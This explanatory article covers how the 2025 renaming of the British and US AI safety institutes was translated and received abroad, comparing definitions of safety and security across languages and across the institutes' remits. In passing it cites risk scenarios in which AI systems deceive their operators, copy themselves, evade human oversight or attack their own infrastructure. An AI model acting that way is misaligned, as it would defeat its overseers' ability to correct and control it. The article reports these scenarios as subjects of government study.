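# How other countries received the 2025 renaming of the British and US AI safety institutes

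## Safety and security in English and in other languages

On 14 February 2025 the United Kingdom's public body for testing artificial intelligence (AI) changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Its US counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In December the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten government bodies had launched a year earlier, also dropped "safety" from its name. Officials, scholars and journalists elsewhere had to translate the new names and judge what had changed in practice. One reading is that the renamings removed risks from an agenda that many countries shared (the narrowing reading). Another is that "safety" had always covered a mixture of safety and security, and that the new names only stated this openly (the explicitness reading). Foreign governments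 made few direct comments, so much of the evidence comes indirectly from how they translated the names, what they called their own institutes, and which risks they went on studying together.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises ministers and other agencies. It usually has no regulatory power, so it cannot fine a developer or keep a model off the market. The British government announced its institute on 2 November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, to evaluate risks from frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. The computer scientist Xingyu Zhao recounts this in the paper *此安全非彼安全* (2026), titled "Not All anquan Is the Same" in English. No statute fixes the scope of such a body, so outsiders have to infer it from the name and the published remit.

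Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, especially harm from accidents, faults or a system's own behaviour. Engineers use the word similarly. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international standards bodies follow when they write about safety, defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and Zhao adds that risk in the guide combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Security means protection against deliberate attack or abuse. In government, it often means national security and the fight against crime.

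AI researchers have not kept to the engineers' usage. Some use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, while others use it to mean alignment, the effort to steer AI systems toward human values and goals. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats the second usage as a serious error and argues that alignment should not count as part of safety at all. Few people in the AI institutes would go that far, but the word's meaning was already in dispute before anyone proposed to replace it.

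### Two ways of drawing the line

The most common way to distinguish safety from security is by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains this with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To let Bob detect damage, she uses a public formula to compute a short number from the message, the checksum S = CRC(*m*), and sends it with the message. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, *m′*, and checks whether CRC(*m′*) = S. If noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ.

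Now suppose an attacker, Eve, can intercept and change Alice's messages to Bob. The checksum is useless against her because she can write a different message, run the public formula on it and attach the new result, and Bob's check will pass. Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold. Eve can still change the message, but she cannot compute the matching code without the key. The harm in both cases is a corrupted message, but which tool works depends on whether someone corrupted it on purpose.

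Lin and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They define a system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and as secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, while a medical system may protect its records well but give biased diagnoses. They class bias, misaligned objectives and even threats to human existence as safety problems, and data poisoning and model theft as security problems.

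Misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, is hard to place in this scheme. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a polite letter in a bank's name has malicious intent but does not attack the chatbot, which works as its makers built it. Strictly speaking, this case falls outside the definition of security as resistance to attacks on the system. Lin and colleagues nonetheless list intentional misuse for disinformation or malicious code among the security concerns of chatbots, so they seem to follow the user's intent more than the letter of their definition. They also list the avoidance of "inherently harmful instructions" under safety, so a model that explains how to make a weapon could count as either a safety or a security problem.

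Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have another way to distinguish safety from security, by the direction of the harm. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) describes safety as the possibly harmful impact of a system on its environment, and security as the harmful impact of the environment on the system. The paper, written for a conference that the British institute held in Berkeley in November 2024, three months before its renaming, adds that the AI community uses "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. Zhao uses the same formula and says that it captures the difference well, though it is not a complete definition.

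The formula is older than the debate about AI. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, has nearly the same idea in its online vocabulary, Electropedia. It defines *safety* (2013) as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the units in question and *security* (2013) as freedom from unacceptable risk to those units "from the outside", and neither definition mentions malice.

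Classifying a problem as safety or security by intent gives the same result as classifying it by the direction of harm in easy cases. A faulty autopilot that crashes a plane is a safety problem by either test, and a hacker who steals a file is a security problem. The two tests give different results in two kinds of case. If a flood destroys a data centre, the harm is unintended but runs from the environment to the system. If somebody uses a working AI system to hurt other people, the harm is deliberate but runs outward from the system. Such misuse matters a great deal for AI policy, while the flood hardly does. Bloomfield and Rushby want "safety" to keep its traditional sense of unintended harm to the system's environment, and they include harm that "rogue users" set off. On their account, a good part of what governments now call AI security would be safety.

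Safety and security still affect each other in engineering. Zhao gives the example of a cyberattack, a security event, that can cause a safety accident by making a train's brakes fail. Safety measures can also weaken security, since an emergency password or a remote diagnostic port that engineers add for safety gives an attacker a new way in. Zhao argues that studying how the two interact requires first telling them apart.

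### Two senses of "security"

The term "AI security" is also ambiguous. It can mean protecting AI systems against attacks, such as theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model) or tampering with its training data. It can also mean protecting a country and its people against those who use AI, such as terrorists, hostile states and criminals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, identifies this confusion between cybersecurity for AI and the national security implications of AI. The experts ranked a standard taxonomy of such terms ninth among cost-effective priorities.

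"AI security" can mean protecting a model or protecting a country from people who use one. The first is mostly a job for the model's developer and computer security specialists, while the second takes police, intelligence agencies and experts on biology or fraud, even if the model itself is secure. The British announcement stressed national security and criminal misuse, which made clear that it meant the second, but a foreign reader who saw only the name could easily have expected a cybersecurity agency.

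The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which the British government supported, defined security as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. It counted preventing nefarious uses as part of safety, a choice that Lin and colleagues criticise as too broad. One month later, the British government put the same risks, criminal and hostile uses of AI, under "security".

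"Security" can also cover accidents. Gekker and colleagues write that AI security standards should protect systems from unintentional failures as well as from attacks. An older example appears in an online glossary for critical infrastructure at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which records that ENTSOG, the association of European gas network operators, includes "technical safety" in security. English has separate words for safety and security but no agreed distinction between them. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that the meaning of both words varies considerably with context, even within the protection of critical infrastructure, where several engineering disciplines have to work together.

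### What other languages do

The IEC notes in its definitions of both terms that many languages have only one word for safety and security, which is true of the everyday word. This does not mean that their speakers cannot make the distinction, or that their institutions do not make it. English is nevertheless often said to be unusual in having the distinction at all. Spiekermann, a scholar of information systems, writes that most languages do not differentiate between the two, and cites German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish.

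Several languages that have one everyday word for both safety and security use a special term for security in nuclear power, where preventing accidents and preventing theft or sabotage are separate duties. EuroVoc, the European Union's multilingual thesaurus, lists these terms in its entry for nuclear security, which the Finnish vocabulary service ONKI publishes online as *sécurité nucléaire*. German has *nukleare Sicherung* rather than *Sicherheit*, Italian has *protezione nucleare*, and Swedish has a phrase that means "nuclear physical protection". The Slovak term is a full description, "physical protection of nuclear materials and nuclear facilities".

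Some languages have one ordinary word for both safety and security, so a writer who means only one of them has to qualify the word.

- In Chinese the word is *anquan*. Zhao shows it at work in national standards, where functional safety is *gongneng anquan* and information security is *xinxi anquan*. The qualifier carries the distinction, and the trouble starts when a writer needs the bare concepts side by side: "security-informed safety" comes out as something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". A second word, *anbao*, already exists for the guarding of people and premises, and Zhao proposes to extend it to computing.
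- German has *Sicherheit*. In the English edition of its *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS gives one dimension the double title "Safety and Security" and the single letter S. Inside that dimension it separates accidental injury or property damage from the falsification of data.
- Spanish has *seguridad*, and again an adjective does the sorting. The Spanish entry at ONKI contrasts *seguridad física*, against criminal acts, with *seguridad tecnológica*, against radiation hazards.
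- Portuguese has *segurança* and Italian *sicurezza*. For nuclear security both languages turn to a word for "protection", although ONKI also gives a Portuguese alternative, *segurança nuclear extrínseca*, which keeps the general word and marks the threat as external.
- Russian has *bezopasnost*, which appears both in the ordinary phrase for workplace safety rules and in the name of the Federal Security Service.

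Zhao uses the example of a self-driving car to illustrate how using one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security could do harm. The car's makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified, but an attacker could get round the signature check on a software update and change how readily the car recognises an obstacle. This security hole would defeat the safety argument. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may check only whether the hazard analysis is thorough and not ask for a model of the attacker. Zhao gives no count of real reviews that went wrong, so the example does not show how often the confusion does harm.

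Korean and Japanese separate safety from security and also have different words for different kinds of security. Korean has *anjeon* for safety, *anbo* for national security and *boan* for the protection of information, systems and premises. Japanese has *anzen* for safety and *anzen hosho*, literally "guarantee of safety", for national security, and mostly uses the English loanword *sekyuriti* for computer security. A Korean or Japanese translator of "AI security" therefore has to decide whether the phrase refers to defending the country or defending computers, which the English leaves open. A Japanese translator can partly avoid that choice by using *sekyuriti*, though the word suggests computer security more than national security.

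French has the words *sécurité* and *sûreté* for "safety" and "security", but which corresponds to which depends on the industry. In nuclear power, *sécurité* concerns criminal acts and *sûreté* concerns accidental radiation, and ONKI's French entry warns readers not to confuse them. In aviation, the meanings are reversed. Quebec's language authority, the Office québécois de la langue française, gives *sûreté aérienne* as the equivalent of "aviation security", against malicious acts, and *sécurité aérienne* as the equivalent of "aviation safety".

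Most industrial vocabulary follows aviation in using *sûreté* for "security" and *sécurité* for "safety". The IEC translates "security" as *sûreté* in *Security aspects* (2023), its guide for authors of standards, and "safety" as *sécurité* in the machinery part of its *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary* (2023). FranceTerme, the French government's terminology database, likewise translates "industrial security" as *sûreté industrielle* (2013), though its definition includes measures that reduce the consequences of accidents. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses *sécurité* for "security" in the French title of *Security and resilience* (2025). Both French words come from the Latin *securitas*, freedom from care, as the Office québécois de la langue française notes under *sûreté*. The Office also observes in its transport vocabulary that everyday speakers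 of French and of English mostly treat the two terms as synonyms. The French name of an AI institute is therefore a poor guide to its remit unless the reader knows which industry's usage its founders followed.

### Five risks, sorted three ways

The table lists five risks that AI institutes might study and classifies each by intent, direction and the word a Chinese speaker would use. Loss of control means harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot correct.

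| Risk | By intent | By direction | In a one-word language (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lending model turns down applicants unfairly because of bias | Safety: nobody meant it | Safety: the system harms people outside it | *anquan* |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security: deliberate attack | Security: the outside harms the system | *anquan*, or more exactly *xinxi anquan* (information security) |
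| A model helps someone build a biological weapon | Security: deliberate misuse | Safety: harm runs outward from the system | *anquan*, or *guojia anquan* (national security) |
| Criminals use AI to commit fraud | Security: deliberate misuse | Safety: harm runs outward from the system | *anquan* |
| Loss of control | Safety: no person intends the harm | Safety: harm runs outward from the system | *anquan* |

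Three of the five risks belong to security when sorted by intent, but only stolen weights do when sorted by direction. A critic who sorts by direction could therefore take a change from "safety" to "security" to mean that an institute was abandoning nearly all of its work, while someone who sorts by intent would think it might drop only bias and loss of control. The two could disagree about how much the institute had given up even if they agreed about everything it does.

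The bias row depends on what counts as harm. Lin and colleagues treat bias as a safety matter, but functional safety in the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* covers only bodily injury and property damage, which excludes an unfair refusal of credit. A reader who understands safety in this older engineering sense would not expect bias to be part of a safety institute's programme, and so would not notice its absence.

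Loss of control is harder to classify than the table suggests, because the intent test assumes that the adversary is a person. Gekker and colleagues include among their priorities the case in which an advanced AI system attacks the infrastructure it runs on, and they plan for it as they would for any other attacker, with the ordinary methods of computer security. If that view spreads, an institute could study loss of control as a security problem without changing its experiments, and its name alone would not show whether it does.

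Literal translations of "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" would both use *anquan* in Chinese and *Sicherheit* in German. Unless the translator adds a qualifier or includes the English name, readers cannot tell from the translation that the institute was renamed.

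## What "safety" covered in the institutes' work before 2025

Judging whether the renamings narrowed the institutes' work requires knowing what it covered before the names changed. The evidence is in founding documents and announcements from November 2023 to January 2025. Because these record what governments planned rather than how staff divided their time, they are better evidence that a risk was in scope than that staff spent much time on it.

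### The British remit

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government had announced in April 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government listed four areas that the first evaluations would probably cover:

- whether a model could help malicious people with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, weapons acquisition or large-scale disinformation;
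- societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to trust in institutions;
- how well a system's safeguards hold up against determined attackers, and whether its weights are secure;
- loss of control, which evaluators would study by testing whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

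Bias was in scope from the beginning. The UK government listed it among the societal impacts and suggested research on techniques for finding it in training data. The launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described a range of risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

The founding paper ends by defining AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental", and AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage, steal or leak them. Under these definitions, a terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a weapon is a safety problem, and would be a security problem only if he attacked the chatbot itself. The government added that both safety and security were in scope. Its definition of "AI security" was therefore about cybersecurity,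 which differs from the intended meaning of the term in the institute's later name.

The paper also covered national security. The government argued that only states could run evaluations in this field, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge, and it promised that the institute would draw on experts from defence and national security. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute from its launch, said at the renaming that its focus had always been on security. That description fits the first and third areas on the list but not the second, and it fits the fourth only if a model can count as an adversary.

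In its third progress report, the UK AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its societal work as a research director. By then the institute had hired 23 technical researchers and begun testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before their release. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes some of the institute's methods. "Human uplift" studies examine misuse by comparing how much an AI system and existing tools such as internet search each help someone with a harmful task. Other tests examine agents, systems that can make longer plans and use tools such as web browsers with little supervision. The institute wanted to test agents because a system that acts more independently has more ways to do harm.

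The government used "safety" more narrowly for the summit at Bletchley Park, where it launched the institute, than for the institute itself, whose agenda included societal harms. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the talks would focus on misuse and loss of control, which left out most societal harms. Other forums, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe, were already working on other harms, and the government said it did not mean to minimise the wider societal risks.

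Foreign governments welcomed the institute without discussing the word "safety". In statements the UK government published with its press release, Japan hoped for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, used almost the same phrase. Singapore mentioned testing the safety of frontier systems, and Canada mentioned safe and responsible development. Germany was less enthusiastic, saying only that it was "interestedly taking notice" and looked forward to exploring cooperation.

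### The US institute and TRAINS

The US institute's early announcements were less specific about risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, established the institute at President Biden's direction, and Raimondo released its strategy in May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarises the strategy in three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread its practices, and to support the institutions that work on it. The summary names no particular harm and mentions only technical problems, such as the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI.

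The institute made its most explicit commitment to security six months later. On 20 November 2024, the day before the network's launch, it announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, NIST listed the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". The institute chaired the taskforce, and the other members came from the Department of Defense (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests and assess national security risks together.

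The taskforce's stated purposes included stopping adversaries from misusing American technology and maintaining American leadership in AI. NIST nevertheless described it as implementing a whole-of-government approach to "AI safety", so an official in 2024 could use the word for work that included military capabilities. The taskforce continued after the institute was renamed CAISI, and NIST reports that by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

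At least one foreign observer had noticed this emphasis before TRAINS. Milo Rignell's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, published by the French think tank Institut Montaigne in January 2024, called for a French AI authority and described the British and US approach as centred on evaluating risks to national security. Rignell's examples were misuse for biological, chemical or cyber attacks and loss of control of AI systems that behave like a computer virus. This account, written a year before the renaming, is close to the explicitness reading. But Rignell also reported that the US institute's research centred on technologies for protecting privacy, so the paper did not present national security as that institute's only concern.

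### What the partners signed

The network's two founding texts cover risks in much less detail than the British remit does. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the first in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) uses "safety" fourteen times in its numbered paragraphs, mostly in phrases such as "the science of AI safety" and sometimes in proper names. "Security" appears once, in "research security practices", which refers to protecting research. "Safe" and "secure" appear together once, in "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation". The leaders defined neither safety nor security and named no specific risk. They agreed to consider sharing information about models and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents", but did not define those harms or incidents.

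The network's mission statement of 21 November 2024 follows the same pattern. Its text uses "safety" fifteen times and "security" once, in a list of things for countries to promote together: "AI safety, security, inclusivity, and trust" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Listing both words suggests that the drafters thought they differed, but the statement defines neither. Its four priorities (research, testing, guidance and inclusion) are kinds of activity rather than kinds of harm. The members described themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so a body did not need the label to belong. The European Commission, for example, took part through its AI Office.

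Ministers had been more concrete in Seoul on 22 May 2024, when 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate ministerial statement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the text as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Its section headed "Safety" uses the phrase "safety and security" four times and names two severe risks. A model might help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight through deception or by replicating itself without permission. The ministers' principles for "AI safety and security" were transparency, explainability, privacy, accountability, human oversight and data protection, most of which have little to do with stopping an attacker. By May 2024, governments were already using the two words together for a mixture of subjects that neither word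 covers in its strict sense.

The agenda of the network's first meeting also went beyond national security. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), one of the meeting's three tracks covered AI-generated content and techniques for showing where digital content comes from. Fraudsters use AI-generated content, but people may also want to know whether a picture is real when no crime is involved.

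### The International AI Safety Report

The fullest account of the risks that governments were discussing together came in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired a group of 96 experts, with an advisory panel that 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD had nominated. The British institute provided part of the secretariat. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, sorted thirteen risks into three groups:

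- Malicious use covers fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, and biological and chemical attacks.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems, bias and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover the labour market, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

The report's glossary counts misuse as a safety matter, as the British definitions of 2023 do, and limits security to technical interference. Its definition of safety also covers costly malfunctions. It does not obviously cover copyright or market concentration, and the report's title alone is weak evidence that the experts regarded all thirteen risks as safety problems. The case for bias is stronger because the report lists it among the malfunctions, which the definition includes.

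The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), kept "safety" in its title but narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer addressed several non-security subjects: bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The title is therefore not a reliable guide to the report's scope. The secretariat included the same British institute under its new name. Bengio attributed the narrower scope to extensive consultation and to a wish to complement other efforts, including a new United Nations scientific panel.

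### France chooses *sécurité*

France signed the Seoul Statement and the mission statement before it had its own institute. On 31 January 2025, two weeks before the British renaming, it announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). LNE (2025), the national metrology and testing laboratory and an INESIA member, gives the English name as National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. An Indiplomacy article that draws on the French foreign ministry uses the same name.

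Two government bodies lead INESIA: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise. Its members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, LNE, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) explains that the government created no new legal structure for them. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interviewee says that the four organisations had already worked together on these subjects for over a year, so the project was not a response to events in London.

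INESIA's tasks extend beyond security, although its name and leadership suggest a security agency and the economy ministry said it would guarantee "national security in this field". LNE lists three tasks: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. An engineer would usually treat an unreliable model as a matter of safety or quality. The ministry also wanted tools for supervising the use of AI in medicine and education, and the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle, in *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), presented INESIA as a way to create trust. The committee called it a first in Europe, although the British institute was by then more than a year old.

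English accounts of the launch use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. In one article, Campus France calls INESIA an institute for assessing the "security" of AI and, a few paragraphs later, one for its "evaluation and safety". It describes the network's aims as "security, inclusiveness and trust", while LNE has "safety, inclusivity and trust". The network's own list had four items, with safety and security side by side. Most likely, a French text used *sécurité* for both, and two translators then translated that word differently into English. If so, an official French account of the network had dropped the distinction before any institute changed its name.

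The French government could have used *sûreté* instead of *sécurité*. Institut Montaigne had translated "AI Safety Institute" as *Institut de Sûreté de l'IA*, using the word a nuclear engineer might choose, and wrote of risks of *sûreté* and *sécurité* as distinct. French usage varies between industries, so the French name alone does not show which sense the government meant, but the English name and the choice of the defence secretariat both suggest security. Neither LNE nor Campus France explains the wording.

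The name also does not show that French officials had turned against "safety". In the same month, Clara Chappaz, the minister who announced INESIA, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, signed a joint foreword to the report that Bengio chaired. The foreword ends its case for adoption with "safety brings trust!" INESIA joined a network of "safety institutes" with "Security" in its English name, and LNE presented this as unremarkable. France had no English "safety" label to give up, and after 14 February the British name resembled the French one more closely than before. This does not show whether France wanted Britain to change its institute's name, or would have accepted a smaller shared agenda.

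### How much was security already?

The table shows which of five risks each of four sources from before the renamings names. "No" means only that the source does not name the risk, and the list of subjects for TRAINS was open-ended.

| Risk | British remit, 2023 | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | TRAINS announcement, 2024 | Bengio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
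| Attacks on AI systems themselves | Yes | Yes | No | In the glossary, under security |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes, as a principle | No | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only help with weapons appears in all four. Governments already treated deliberate misuse, the main subject of the later British name, as central to AI safety, so the explicitness reading is right about misuse. It is much weaker on bias and privacy, because the British government had put both in its institute's remit and no usual definition of security covers biased outputs. Loss of control falls between these cases. Most governments listed it separately from misuse, but Rignell had already counted it as a national security risk.

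The baseline also differs for each body. If the British institute stopped studying bias after February 2025, it gave up work promised in its founding paper. A loss is harder to establish for the US institute, because its announcements named few risks outside national security. The network had not promised its members any work on bias. The closest most members had come to such a commitment was the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Bengio and colleagues describe it as recognising fairness and privacy among the broader impacts of AI but associating "particular safety risks" with the frontier. A partner government that wanted to object to the loss of bias research could therefore cite Britain's remit more easily than any commitment the network had made.

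## February 2025: the British institute becomes the AI Security Institute

On 10 and 11 February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. J.D. Vance, who had become US vice-president three weeks earlier, told the delegates that an earlier conference had been about AI safety and that he was there to discuss AI opportunity. According to the Spectator's transcript, he also complained that such conferences were often "too risk-averse". The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that the "AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

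Vance used "safety" to mean too much caution and the agenda of an earlier summit. He was not contrasting accidents with attacks. Wesley Hodges, a sympathetic commentator, noted that Vance did not want "all concerns about safety" to go out of the window (*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). But some people in Washington already disliked the word. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes Kara Frederick, later an assistant to President Trump, who called the term "AI safety" "radioactive in some very conservative circles". A government that wanted good relations with the new administration therefore had a reason to drop the word, even if it intended to continue the same work.

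### The declaration that Britain did not sign

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the summit's declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Britain and the United States were the only members of the network that did not sign. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore all signed, as did China.

The declaration still supported AI safety. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in cooperation on AI safety. It also called twice for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities, though it never used the noun "security". One of its six main priorities included safe and secure AI, and the other five concerned access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

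The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and not enough on the "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The security objection has some basis, since the text contains nothing about weapons or cyberattacks. But a note at its head, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, restricts it to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Britain had hosted one of those summits and co-chaired another. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

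Many observers suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". The Law Gazette wrote that the two governments had declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because the text was too vague and the US, which gave no reasons, presumably because it disliked regulation. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also casts doubt on the "undeniably convenient narrative" of alignment with Trump and discusses possible domestic causes. In July 2025 a minister repeated the government's explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and described Britain as a leader in "AI security" (Twycross 2025).

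Downing Street was already using that vocabulary before the institute was renamed. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street said on 11 February that the declaration did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security". Two days later Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that Britain was about to replace "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. The timing makes American influence plausible, but Vance's speech itself is less likely to have been the cause, because a new team shared with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, would normally take more than three days to arrange.

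### What Kyle announced

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of foreign and defence ministers, officers and diplomats. His department published a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and the text of his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February he made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), and sent a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. The four texts overlap a good deal, but a foreign official who read only one could have missed something important.

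| Subject | Press release, 14 February | Speech, 14 February | Statement, 24 February | Letter, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work with the defence laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing models from any country | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing research or test results with allies | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bias and freedom of speech outside the focus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
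| Other programmes that deal with bias | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risks from AI systems themselves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claim that the work or priorities stay the same | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The clearest addition was the criminal misuse team, which would study crimes that threaten British citizens, starting with the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government was also tackling such images through a new offence of owning AI tools optimised to make them. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the "dual-use" scientific abilities of frontier models, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Other partners were the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is hard to tell how much of this was new, because the press release puts the defence partnership in the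 future tense, but Kyle's letter said that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the defence laboratory and would "continue" to work with partners across government.

Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and said that a risk was a risk regardless of its origin. He did not name China, though he had mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek earlier in the speech as an example of how suddenly AI could advance.

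In Munich, Kyle said of the test results that "we can't discuss these results publicly" but that Britain would share them with "our allies". In the statement to Parliament, he promised that allies would receive the research and called this a sign of Britain's commitment to "our shared security". He did not say who the allies were. Kenya and Singapore had joined Britain in the network, which was devoted to sharing the science of AI safety, but neither text mentions the network or makes clear whether those two countries would see the results.

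### What he excluded

All four texts set bias and freedom of speech aside, in slightly different words. In the press release and the letter, the institute "will not focus on" them, which is a decision about the future. In the written statement, the team's work "doesn't centre on" them, which describes the present and allows for some minor work on them. In Munich, Kyle said the staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists and not politicians. Taken literally, that would let them measure bias by somebody else's definition. The press release is the least ambiguous version, and most journalists worked from it.

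Kyle excluded two subjects, biased outputs and freedom of speech, but only biased outputs had been on the institute's 2023 list of evaluation subjects. The institute had never promised to study freedom of speech. Kyle may have named it with American critics in mind, since Vance had warned in Paris against turning AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship", but no official gave that as the reason. The texts contain nothing about privacy or disinformation, which were also on the 2023 list. Critics who assumed that the institute had dropped them were inferring it from the new name and the general emphasis on crime.

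On the day of the announcement, Meyer (2025) asked the government who would take over the work on bias, but had received no reply when *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* was published. Ten days later, Kyle said his department dealt with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems that organisations adopt. He did not say that either programme would test frontier models for bias. That matters if MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, is right that developers have to deal with bias in the model itself and cannot leave it to the businesses that use the model.

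Whether the institute still seemed concerned with loss of control depended largely on which text people read. Meyer's article, first published the evening before the speech, concluded that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on" AI that runs out of control. This was a reasonable reading of the press release, which lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse but not loss of control. But in Munich Kyle said that the scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He called these "security risks" of tomorrow. In October 2025 a minister, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's concerns.

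### "The work won't change"

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change, but this renewed focus will ensure" that citizens and allies would be protected. The release also calls the institute "revitalised" and the day's news a "reset". Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that the focus had been on security "from the start", and Kyle's written statement referred to priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

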